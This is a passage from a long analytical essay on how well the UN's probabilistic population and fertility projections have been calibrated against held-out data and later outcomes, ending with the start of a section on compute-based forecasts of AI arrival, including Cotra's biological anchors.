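4. Convert the two series into birth rates and death rates by age. Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2015) describe this step, and some limitations of the 2014 version, in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*.
5. Feed the rates into the age-by-age accounts.

For one sex, with N five-year age groups, the accounts are

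n(1,t+1) = B(1,t) × n(1,t) + … + B(N,t) × n(N,t) + m(1,t)

n(x+1,t+1) = S(x,t) × n(x,t) + m(x+1,t)

where n(x,t) is the number of women in age group x at time t, B(x,t) is the number of daughters per woman in that group who are born during the period and survive it, S(x,t) is the share of the group still alive at the end, and m(x,t) is net migration into the group. The top group also keeps its own survivors. There is nothing random in these equations, so all the uncertainty comes from the rates.

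The 80% interval for Egypt's population in 2100 ran from 96 to 184 million. Each simulation produces a whole population by age, so the same 2,000 simulations also give an interval for anything that can be calculated from ages. Egypt had 10.7 people aged 20 to 64 for every person aged 65 or over, and the model projected 1.4 by 2100, with an 80% interval of 1.0 to 2.0. Even the upper end is far below 10.7, so pension planners could be more confident of a steep fall in this ratio than of the projected total population.

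### What stayed fixed, and how the long-run level moved

The country-level parameters vary from one simulated future to the next, but several structural assumptions hold in all 2,000. Fertility falls and then partly recovers. All countries' parameters come from the same worldwide distributions. The starting population and past fertility rates exactly match the UN's estimates. Net migration follows a single path assumed by the UN. This remained the case until the 2024 edition, for which the UN Population Division's *Methodology of the United Nations population estimates and projections* (2024) describes the first probabilistic migration model for all countries.

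The long-run level μ affects end-of-century projections more than any other assumption, and the UN changed it twice in four years.

| UN edition | Long-run level of low fertility | How it was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.85 for every country | UN analysts' judgement |
| 2010 | 2.1 for every country | Modellers' judgement, from the replacement level |
| 2012 | A separate level for each country | Estimated, with the world average capped at 2.1 |

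In the 2008 edition, projected fertility in a country below 1.85 children per woman rose by 0.05 every five years until it reached 1.85. For the 2010 edition, the UN used the new model's median as its main projection, and projected fertility rose in many countries, including much of Europe. The demographers Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu argued that nothing justified projecting a return towards 2.1 in Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. National statistical agencies there projected lower rates than the UN did, and surveys found no strong desire for more children. The evidence for recovery came mostly from Europe, which had 19 of the 21 countries that had entered Phase III by 2010.

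Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they changed the model so that the data could answer it:

f(c,t+1) = μ(c) + ρ(c) × (f(c,t) − μ(c)) + ε(c,t)

Each country now has its own long-run level μ(c) and its own ρ(c), drawn from worldwide distributions like the parameters of the decline. The world average of μ(c) could lie anywhere from 0 to 2.1, and the data practically ruled out values below 1.6. The projections barely changed for most of the 21 countries, but Singapore's long-run level came out at 1.5 instead of 2.1, much as the critics had said it should. The other four East Asian economies had not yet had a recovery that met the definition, so their values of μ(c) and ρ(c) came from the world distribution, which was estimated mostly from European data.

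Raftery later noted in the interview that the estimated world average was 1.85, the same figure the UN's analysts had used before, and credited the demographers' intuition. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the analysts and the model drew on much the same European experience.

Lowering the model's fixed long-run fertility level from 2.1 matters more than any of the uncertainty inside the original model. If Italy's fertility tended to 1.5, like Singapore's, with ρ unchanged, its expected value in 2095–2100 would be about 1.48 instead of 1.98. That is below the published 80% interval of 1.68 to 2.26.

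*A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* (2023) raises the same doubt about pooling. It proposes that projections for countries with fewer than 1.5 children per woman should draw on data from other such countries rather than from the whole world. That is reasonable, but it leaves fewer countries to learn from, and modelers still have to choose the cutoff.

*Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* describes a more general remedy, model averaging. A forecaster assigns each competing model a starting probability, updates those probabilities with the data, and uses them to weight the models' forecasts. The resulting interval includes uncertainty about which model is right, but only among the models considered.

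### Tests on withheld data

Raftery's group ran its main test of the whole method before the UN adopted it, and published the results in 2012. They fitted the models to data for 1950 to 1990, projected the populations of 159 countries to 2010, and compared the projections with what had happened. They report that the projections of population, fertility and life expectancy were reasonably accurate and the intervals "reasonably well calibrated".

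Alkema and colleagues published detailed figures for two earlier tests of the fertility model alone, one using data up to 1980 and the other using data up to 1995. The table gives the coverage of the intervals, calculated from the shares of countries that fell above and below them.

| Data up to | Period checked | 80% interval | 95% interval | Below the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1980–85 | 78% | 94% | 11% |
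| 1980 | 1985–90 | 79% | 92% | 10% |
| 1980 | 1990–95 | 78% | 89% | 14% |
| 1980 | 1995–2000 | 72% | 87% | 21% |
| 1980 | 2000–05 | 72% | 91% | 21% |
| 1980 | 2005–10 | 78% | 94% | 15% |
| 1995 | 1995–2000 | 77% | 90% | 19% |
| 1995 | 2000–05 | 75% | 93% | 19% |
| 1995 | 2005–10 | 84% | 95% | 11% |

Coverage is mostly a few percentage points below the nominal level, which is good for a forecast reaching 30 years ahead. But the fertility forecasts tended to be too high, as the UN's had been under its older methods. About 10% of countries should fall below an 80% interval, but about 20% did in 1995–2005. Fertility was also below the median forecast in more than 60% of countries.

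Part of the shortfall arises because the model treats the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact, although in many countries they rest on surveys that disagree. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values*, added a level to the model for the bias and measurement error of each data source. This widened the intervals for countries that depend on surveys and brought coverage close to the stated probabilities.

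The modellers' hindsight is harder to allow for. In the 1990 test, the model was fitted only to data up to 1990, but the people who chose the double-logistic curve, the recovery phase and the level of 2.1 had seen data up to about 2008. Alkema and colleagues gave the good calibration in their tests as one reason for keeping the simple autoregressive model, so the withheld data influenced the choice of structure. The 159 countries also exclude 38 where HIV had spread through the general population, because death rates there follow a different pattern. A forecaster in 1990 couldn't have drawn up that list, since much of the epidemic in southern Africa came later.

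The Uncertain Population of Europe, a project covering 18 European countries, used the errors of old official forecasts to produce 80% intervals for fertility about 1.7 children wide. The Bayesian model's averaged about 0.6. Alkema and colleagues defended their narrower intervals by arguing that official forecasters had badly underestimated the fall in fertility, and that their own model would have made much smaller errors. That may be true, but their model was designed after the fall and incorporated it, whereas the old forecasts show how large errors are when the forecaster doesn't know what is coming. A held-out test therefore can't settle which width is right.

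### A test on regions within countries

Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2018), in *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates*, extended the method to provinces and states. They collected fertility rates for 1,092 regions in 47 countries, none in Africa, and ran held-out tests for 1995–2010 and 1990–2010.

The method that worked best multiplied each simulated national fertility path by a regional factor. The factor starts at the region's current ratio to the national rate and drifts slowly towards 1, with random shocks, so that regions can overtake one another. The method's average error was 0.205 children in the shorter test and 0.323 in the longer one, a little over half the errors of 0.365 and 0.590 from a baseline in which fertility never changes.

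The model's coverage depended on where the test began. For 1995–2010, the 80% intervals contained 82.0% of outcomes and the 95% intervals contained 96.3%. For 1990–2010, the figures were 70.0% and 84.8%, and the forecasts were too high by about 0.2 children on average. The longer test had 4,144 outcomes. If these had been independent, a calibrated 80% interval would have contained within about one percentage point of 80% of them, and a result of 70% would have been overwhelming evidence that the model was wrong. But they were not independent, because a single event can move thousands of them at once. The data up to 1990 gave the model no sign of the drop in fertility that surprised the UN's forecasters around then, while the shorter test started after much of the drop had happened.

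### How many tests are 159 countries?

Juha Alho and the statistician Bruce Spencer objected to counting countries as if each were a separate experiment, and Keilman repeated the point with his 56 African countries. A standard formula gives an idea of how much evidence correlated countries provide. If n results each have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, their average is as uncertain as the average of

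n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent results. With n = 159 and r = 0.1, this is 159 / 16.8, or about nine. Even a weak correlation destroys most of the sample, and adding countries hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten. The National Research Council's estimates within regions were higher than 0.1, so this is not an extreme value, though pairs of countries on different continents may well have less.

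In nine independent tests, calibrated 80% intervals would often contain the actual value anywhere from about 55% to 100% of the time. In 159 such tests, they would nearly always contain it between about 74% and 86% of the time.

In this formula, r is the correlation between the quantities being averaged. For the average error, which shows whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, r is the correlation between countries' errors, and nine is the right order of magnitude. Hits and misses are less correlated than errors, because a small shared surprise that raises outcomes puts more countries above their intervals but fewer below, so coverage changes little. If errors follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.1, hits on 80% intervals have a correlation of less than 0.01, and the 159 countries are equivalent to about 80 independent tests of coverage. If the errors have a correlation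 of 0.5, the countries are equivalent to about six. Coverage can therefore look good even when the forecasts are all too high or all too low, which is roughly what happened in the fertility tests.

Correlation causes a second problem when forecasters add countries or regions together. If a model treats their errors as independent when they are positively correlated, its interval for the total will be too narrow. Ševčíková and colleagues measured this effect in a version of their model that applied the UN's method directly to regions and treated each region's shocks as independent. In the 1995 test, its 80% intervals contained 75.2% of outcomes for individual regions but only 38.7% for the average of all regions in a country. In the 1990 test, the figure for the average was only 26.7%. Allowing for correlation raised coverage of the average to 71.5% in the 1995 test and 60.0% in the 1990 test.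 The method that scaled the national forecast reached 82.5% and 73.3%, because its regional forecasts all move with the national one.

The modellers accepted the point about totals. Raftery and colleagues wrote that their model treats countries as exchangeable, meaning that no country is special in advance, but not as independent. They found little remaining correlation between countries' errors in life expectancy, but expected some in fertility and left it for later work. In *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2012) estimated the correlation between two countries' fertility shocks from whether they share a border, had the same colonial ruler after 1945, and belong to the same UN region. Including those correlations brought intervals for regional fertility closer to their stated coverage in a test on 1990–2010.

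A better model of correlation makes the interval for a region wider and more realistic, but it adds no evidence about the model's structure. All 159 results in the main test come from the same twenty years, and so do the regional results. In July 2014 the UN issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries, and from the 2015 edition the intervals largely replaced the old high and low variants. From then on, published intervals could be checked against later censuses.

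## Published population intervals meet outcomes, 2004 to 2026

The UN issued its first official probabilistic projections in 2014, so they have only just become old enough to evaluate by Keilman's standard. Some European forecasters started earlier, and in 2020 Keilman compared a few of their forecasts with the actual populations of Norway, the Netherlands and France. He believed this was the first evaluation of its kind.

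### Five forecasts for three countries

The Uncertain Population of Europe (UPE) project covered all three countries. It started from the population on 1 January 2003 and ran 3,000 simulations per country, in which fertility, mortality and migration varied about as much as they had in the past. Keilman also used StocProj, a forecast for Norway starting in 1996 that he wrote with two colleagues, and Statistics Netherlands' official Dutch forecast, which started in 2000.

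Both forecasts for Norway were too low from about 2005. After the European Union expanded eastwards, far more workers moved to Norway from the Baltic states and Eastern Europe than either forecast had allowed for. UPE's error exceeded one standard deviation from the first year. StocProj, which had wider intervals, did not miss by that much until 2008, twelve years into the forecast. By 2010 UPE's errors were largest for young children, young adults and the elderly. It did well for people aged 10 to 19 and 55 to 74, because births over seven years cannot affect these groups, and migration and deaths hardly do.

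The actual population of the Netherlands was outside both forecasts' intervals for a few years, then returned to them after 2011 and stayed inside. UPE's 80% interval was narrower than Statistics Netherlands' 67% interval, so UPE estimated much less uncertainty for the same population.

France went wrong at the start. UPE began with 59.635 million people, the figure Eurostat had published for metropolitan France. Statisticians later raised their estimate for that date to 60.102 million. The difference of 467,000 is only 0.8%, slightly more than the 0.65% margin Alho used for the US census. But UPE treated its starting population as exact, so its intervals for the first few years were very narrow. Keilman measured the effect with the Dawid–Sebastiani score:

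ln(σ²) + (μ − y)² / σ²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast, y is the outcome, and a lower score is better. The score for 2005 was 49.6, which puts the actual population more than seven standard deviations from the forecast. When Keilman moved the whole interval up by 467,000, the score fell to 5.2. By 2019 the uncorrected forecast scored 2.0 and the corrected one about 1.7, because the intervals had widened enough to make the error small by comparison. An error in the starting population therefore matters most early in the forecast, as the National Research Council had found for projections without probabilities. Keilman advises treating the starting population as random too, at least in countries without a population register.

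The table shows interval scores for the 80% intervals, divided by expected population.

| Country | Forecast | Year scored | Years ahead | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | StocProj | 2011 | 15 | 0.231 |
| Norway | StocProj | 2018 | 22 | 0.564 |
| Norway | UPE | 2018 | 15 | 0.513 |
| Netherlands | UPE | 2018 | 15 | 0.053 |
| France, starting figure corrected | UPE | 2018 | 15 | 0.069 |

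Keilman concluded that UPE did better than its rivals because its intervals were narrower, but the table suggests otherwise for Norway. Fifteen years ahead, StocProj's wider interval scored less than half as much as UPE's (lower is better), and it also did better on Keilman's three other measures, though only slightly on one. The comparison isn't quite fair to UPE, whose fifteenth year came after about thirteen years of unexpected immigration, compared with about six for StocProj. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the narrower interval was better.

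One of Keilman's measures also favours narrow intervals by construction. He modified the interval score so that, with the settings he chose, it penalises each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval no more than each unit of width. The standard score for an 80% interval penalises the miss ten times as heavily as the width. Under the modified score, narrowing an interval always reduces the width penalty by more than it raises the expected penalty for missing, whatever the forecaster believes. The forecaster would therefore expect the best score from a single number with no interval.

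Five forecasts are a small sample, and the two for Norway missed the same migrants. The results are most informative about migration and starting populations, the two parts of the forecast that the UN treated as certain in 2014. Fertility matters more over longer periods, and the UN did assign probabilities to it.

### Fertility falls further than expected

The clearest misses are in countries where fertility was already low. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* cites a *Financial Times* comparison for South Korea, where the UN had forecast 350,000 births in 2023 and there were 230,000, about a third fewer. Singapore's total fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025, according to Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Raftery's group had estimated Singapore's long-run fertility level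 at 1.5 when it first let that level vary by country. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde puts the current rate at 0.8 in Thailand, in his interview with Thompson, and at 1.06 in Colombia, in remarks quoted in Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*.

None of these figures shows whether the UN's intervals failed. The South Korean comparison uses a central forecast, and an outcome can be far from that forecast and still fall inside a 95% interval. Testing the intervals requires comparing the bounds that the UN published for a country in a given edition with the births registered later. Even then, a few countries that made the news for their low birth rates would be a biased sample.

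Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, ran a broader held-out test, though it did not score the published bounds. They refitted the UN's fertility model to data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006, and each time compared its forecasts for the next fifteen years with reported fertility in the same 144 countries and territories. Overall, the model's 80% and 95% intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes. Its errors appear only when the countries are grouped by their fertility at the start of the forecast.

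The intervals performed worst for countries that started between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman. In this group, 19.6% of outcomes fell below the 80% interval, almost twice the expected 10%, and the interval contained only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years of the forecast. In countries that started below 1.5, the central forecasts were too high by 0.08 children on average and by 0.12 in the last five years. In countries that started at 2.1 or above, they were too low by 0.09. The model projected fertility to fall too slowly in one part of the world and too fast in another, and the pooled figures hid both errors.

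The UN's model erred at low fertility because it set the turning point between decline and recovery too high, at 1.66. Over fifteen years, fertility in these countries tended to rise if it started below about 1.5 and to fall if it started above that. Between 1.5 and 1.66, the model predicted stability or a small rise, but fertility fell on average. Every country that drops to very low fertility passes through this range, as Colombia and Thailand have done.

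The recovery equation makes it hard for fertility to keep falling from a very low level. With the values in the UN's 2010 edition, a country in the recovery phase at 1.2 children per woman has an expected rate fifteen years later of

2.1 − 0.9 × 0.906³ ≈ 1.43

The standard deviation is about 0.14, so the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 1.71. South Korea was below 1.2 in 2006 and fell below 1 within the next fifteen years, about three standard deviations below the middle of that interval. The UN has since given each country its own long-run level. Ciganda and colleagues refitted a version with this change, and it still predicted a rise in South Korea, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, the four places that started below 1.2 in 2006. Fertility fell in all four. People there were marrying later or not at all, and few had children outside marriage, so later marriage reduced births more than it did in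 much of Europe.

The errors at low fertility went in both directions. Romania, Germany and Slovenia recovered from very low levels, and the UN's model tracked their recoveries better than newer competing models did. Poland and Portugal recovered only slightly, while the UN's model projected a larger, continuing rise.

### Why the 1990 to 2010 test looked good

Raftery's group had fitted its models to data up to 1990 and checked them against 2010. That test could hardly have exposed the problem, partly because the data included so few very low fertility rates. By 1995 only 34 countries and territories had ever reported a rate below 1.5, and those reports made up about 3% of the data. By 2023, 89 had done so, and the share had risen to 8%.

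The test also ended in 2010, which favored forecasters who had assumed that fertility would recover. Fertility had dropped below 1.3 in much of Southern, Central and Eastern Europe during the 1990s and risen again in most of those countries during the following decade. Several of the recoveries did not peak until 2015 or 2021, and in Fernández-Villaverde's account the worldwide decline sped up around 2014. Newer tests have the same problem, because the forecasts that Ciganda and colleagues started in 2000 and 2006 ended in 2015 and 2021.

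A third reason is that the test mainly scored populations, which respond slowly to changes in fertility. The UN overestimated South Korea's 2023 births by 120,000, which is about a third of its forecast for births but only about 0.2% of the country's roughly 52 million people. Twenty years of moderate errors in fertility can leave a total population well inside its interval. The errors appear first in the number of small children, and decades later in the number of workers and parents.

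### Will fertility recover?

In the passage that Pielke quotes, the UN's 2024 edition projects that fertility in the group of countries whose populations have already peaked will rise gradually to 1.4 children per woman by 2100, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.8. The UN bases this on 39 countries that have met its definition of a recovery. It also expects progress towards gender equality and better prospects for young people to make having children easier.

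Such rebounds can happen because postponing births temporarily lowers the total fertility rate, even if each woman ends up with as many children as before. The rate rises again once the postponement slows. Demographers call this a tempo effect, and Ciganda and colleagues attribute much of Europe's rise in fertility after 2000 to it. But the end of a tempo effect may not raise fertility permanently, and no such rebound follows where women are having fewer children over their lifetimes.

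The evidence since then has gone mostly against a lasting recovery. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had fertility below 1.5. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006. The UN's sample includes a country once it has had two rises, so a recovery that later reverses still counts as evidence that recoveries happen. Expanding the sample from 21 countries to 39 does not remove that bias.

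Fernández-Villaverde told an audience in London that the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense". He and Patrick Norrick set out the fuller case in *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprints in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Using data on 236 countries since 1950, they separated the part of fertility change that all countries share from each country's own trend. The shared part peaked in 1978. Of the country trends, 219 point downwards and none has levelled off. They found that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern of the recent fall, which is concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women. They conjecture that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and they see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back to 2.1 children per woman.

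The last point is a weaker criticism of the UN than it sounds, because the UN stopped assuming 2.1 children per woman for every country after its 2010 edition and now assumes 1.4 for countries whose populations have already peaked. In their concluding remarks, which Sawyer (2026) reposted, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they don't know whether fertility will recover, and their best guess is a small rise from tempo effects. They expect fertility to stay near 1 in East Asia, settle around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps hold near 1.5 in Northern Europe. For countries already past their peak, this is a few tenths of a child below the UN's assumption. They disagree more with the UN about how far fertility will fall in poorer countries, whose populations are mostly still growing.

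The disagreement is also about current fertility. According to Aris, the two economists put the world's replacement level near 2.2, not 2.1, because more girls and young women die in poor countries, and think world fertility is already at or below that level. In the UN's central projection, fertility takes about two more decades to fall to replacement. The economists also count 37 countries that recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. That implies roughly 18 million projected births, about 13% of the world's yearly total, so the comparison covers a small part of the world. If the UN's estimates of current births are also too high elsewhere, its forecast has a jump-off error in fertility like the one UPE had in the French population, but harder to detect in countries that do not register every birth.

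The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle forecasts fertility from women's schooling, access to contraception, child mortality and population density. In 2024 it projected world fertility of 1.59 children per woman in 2100, against about 1.8 for the UN. The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka criticised the institute's earlier projections for the quality of their starting data and their treatment of countries where fertility is already low. They also criticised the institute for assuming that it could forecast the drivers of fertility and that fertility would keep responding to those drivers as before.

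The held-out tests give these critics some support. In Ciganda and colleagues' tests, a naive baseline that extends each country's recent trend had a median error of 12.6%, against 9.0% for the UN's model. A simple linear model predicted further decline at every level of fertility, but in countries that started below 1.5, fertility rose on average over the next fifteen years. Where fertility was still at or above replacement, the UN's model, the linear model and two others all forecast a steeper average fall than occurred. In Israel the rate stayed near three children per woman, and in Kazakhstan it went up. Lowering every country's forecast because of the misses in East Asia would have made most of these errors worse.

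### The UN's successive figures for 2100

The UN has been lowering its projection of world population at the end of the century. The table gives the highest population in each edition's main projection.

| Edition published | Highest population up to 2100 | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 10.9 billion | 2100 |
| 2019 | 10.9 billion | 2100, still growing |
| 2022 | 10.4 billion | 2086 |
| 2024 | 10.3 billion | 2084 |

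The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from Voronoi, a site that charts published data. Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024) reports that the UN's 2024 edition projects 10.2 billion people in 2100, 700 million (6%) fewer than the UN projected in June 2013. The 2019 projection was about as high as the 2013 one, so nearly all of the reduction came in the next two editions. The UN attributes it to lower than expected fertility in some of the largest countries, above all China, according to the press text in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*. By 2024, nearly a fifth of all countries had fertility rates below 1.4.

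The UN's probability that world population will peak this century changed even more, from around 30% to 80% in the decade to 2024, according to the UN Population Division. A forecaster with sound probabilities will sometimes revise them that much when new data come in, so the change alone does not prove the earlier figure wrong.

Nobody can score a projection for 2100 until then, but later forecasts show how the earlier intervals are holding up so far. For the 2019 edition, Buettner gives a median of 10.9 billion and a range of 9.4 to 12.7 billion, which is the UN's 95% interval. The 2024 figure of 10.2 billion is well inside it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056 and then fall, so it would never reach even the lower end of the 2019 interval. Pielke notes that the UN's own low-fertility scenario peaks at about the same time,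 so the UN had considered such a path and judged it very unlikely.

The 2024 edition appears to be the latest. It is still the flagship report on the UN Population Division's homepage, which lists publications up to June 2026 but no newer edition. Its projections start on 1 January 2024, so demographers can already compare its fertility intervals with two full years of registered births in countries that publish the data quickly.

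### Repairing the intervals

One fix is to change which countries a forecaster learns from. *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* proposed projecting countries below 1.5 children per woman from others like them. The shortage of such countries was an obvious concern, but it is less of one now that 89 have reported rates that low. Because so many of their recoveries failed, a forecaster using them would have to include the countries where fertility fell and stayed low.

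Ciganda and colleagues removed the recovery phase altogether. They trained a small neural network, NeuralTFR, on the histories of 230 countries and territories. It takes the last twelve years of a country's fertility and produces a median and the ends of the 80% and 95% intervals for each of the next fifteen years. It has no data on schooling or income and no long-run level built in. Training minimises a penalty called the quantile loss. If q is the forecast that should have probability τ of lying above the outcome y, the loss is

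τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

For the lower end of an 80% interval, τ is 0.1, so an outcome below that end is penalized nine times as much per unit as one above it. Adding the losses for the two ends and multiplying by ten gives the interval score. Except that it works with the logarithm of fertility, the network is therefore trained on the same measure a demographer would use to judge it.

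NeuralTFR improved modestly on the UN's model. Its median error was 8.4%, not clearly better than the UN model's 9.0%, and its interval scores were 6% to 7% better. A much simpler regression, which uses only the current level of fertility and its last three yearly changes, did about as well. Both models predicted that fertility would rise in South Korea, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan after 2006, as the UN's model had. The advantage may be slightly overstated, because the team designed the regression after seeing how the network had performed on the same historical periods.

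Another repair takes the central forecast from some other method and sets the interval from past errors, much as Stoto did in 1983. Ciganda and colleagues built the intervals for their naive baseline this way. They made forecasts from earlier dates in each country's history, pooled the errors across countries separately for each number of years ahead, and used the spread of those errors to shift the forecast and set its bounds. The baseline had by far the worst interval scores of the five methods they compared. Recalibrating can correct an interval that is too narrow on average, but it can't identify which countries are about to turn around, and the baseline's misses at very low fertility were mostly countries where fertility was higher than it predicted.

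Coverage can also depend on technical choices that few users would hear about. In the simpler regression, the team had to choose how strongly to smooth results from one forecast year to the next. Without smoothing, its 80% intervals for very low fertility contained 61.8% of outcomes in years 11 to 15, compared with 79.6% with the chosen amount. The team properly picked that amount using separate validation data, but on those data the options differed by less than 1% overall.

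A forecaster can also publish wider intervals. UPE's 80% interval for the population of France in 2050 runs from 56.5 to 82.2 million. A Bayesian forecast by Vincent Costemalle, which Keilman sets beside it, gives 68.1 to 75.0 million for 2070, an interval about a quarter as wide at nearly the same forecast horizon. Keilman attributes the difference to how uncertain each forecaster thinks fertility, mortality and migration are. The two intervals cannot both be well calibrated, but France's actual population in either year could easily fall inside both.

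Fertility forecasts for the next decade or so are easier to tell apart. The table compares projections for 130 countries and territories, with average fertility weighted by 2023 population.

| Source | Average fertility | Countries below 1.5 | Countries below 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for 2023 | 1.98 | 44 | 19 |
| UN 2024 edition, for 2038 | 1.81 | 42 | 11 |
| NeuralTFR, for 2038 | 1.76 | 58 | 12 |
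| Simpler regression, for 2038 | 1.75 | 50 | 10 |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, for 2038 | 1.66 | 57 | 24 |

In the UN's central projections, slightly fewer countries have very low fertility in 2038 than in 2023. In NeuralTFR's, the number rises by 14, mostly by 2033, when 57 countries are below 1.5. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation expects about as many countries below 1.5 as NeuralTFR does, but twice as many below 1.3. Ciganda and colleagues think their own figure for the lowest group is more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, since it relies on the same modest recoveries that have mostly reversed.

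## How compute-based AI forecasts were built, 1988 to 2023

The first people to forecast AI from computing power estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, extrapolated the growth of computers to find when they would match that rate, and expected human-level AI at about that time.

### Waiting for computers to match the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. His hardware forecast was very good. Computers reached the projected speed in 2008, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had already revised his forecast. In 1998 he raised his estimate for the brain to 10^14 and expected affordable computers of that power in the 2020s, and in 1999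 he predicted robots with human-level intelligence around 2040.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 operations per second. He treated software as a separate problem and expected a computer to pass for a person in conversation by 2029. He first gave that date in 1999 and has kept it.

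Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also based his forecast on the growth of computing power. His 2009 probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI had 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028, and a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011. Of these three forecasts, only Legg's included a prediction interval that someone could score.

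Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind but ignored how much computation it takes to produce one, a gap that later forecasters tried to fill. Training a modern neural network takes far more computation than running it for a year.

### How much compute would training take?

Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, when she wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how many FLOP a developer would need to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with 2020 algorithms. She could not measure this directly, so she used six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors.

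Three of the anchors assume a large neural network of the ordinary kind. For these she used the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

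Each term has a different kind of support:

- F starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, who put the brain at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra took 10^15 and multiplied it by ten because human designs often do worse than nature's. The multiplier is a judgement.
- P comes from existing networks, which do about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. That gave her a central value of about 3 × 10^14.
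- K and α come from measurements of how much data existing models need. She used central values of 1,700 and 0.8.
- H is almost entirely judgement. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called it "my biggest source of uncertainty".

With F = 10^16, P = 3 × 10^14 and a horizon of about nine hours, the formula gives roughly 6.5 × 10^14 training examples and 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra drew the inputs from distributions, and her simulated median for this case was lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

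Cotra's argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution seems to have selected for over lifetimes of months or years. If so, a trainer might need to watch a model for a comparable time to see whether it had become a better learner. The argument for short horizons was that people can reward good intermediate steps without waiting for the final result, and that models may build long chains of reasoning from short ones. Cotra could not settle the question, so she split the range of horizons into three anchors.

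The other three anchors use biology more directly. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing models need far more data than a person does. For the genome anchor, she kept F but cut the parameter count to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, and assumed a horizon of one to 32 years.

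The evolution anchor is the total computation done by animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each doing as much computation as a tiny worm, about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP. She had not investigated these figures very thoroughly and thought more research could easily improve them.

Before combining the anchors, she ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to values from there up to 10^27. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP for around $1 million, and if that much were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

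| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A thousand times a brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
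| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement, and she said that other people's intuitions might differ. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would be enough, but could see how someone might say a third. Her one piece of evidence against the genome anchor was that nobody had trained a model to pick up new video games as fast as a person, despite various attempts. If the anchor were right, a developer in 2020 could have done this for a few million dollars. By her ordinary scaling formula, it would have cost about $200 million, which explained why no such model existed.

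The table resembles the expert-based population forecasts of Lutz and his colleagues, but one expert supplied all the ranges. Although the medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, the weights affect the forecast date less than that span suggests, because the compute a developer can afford also grows by orders of magnitude.

### When could someone afford it?

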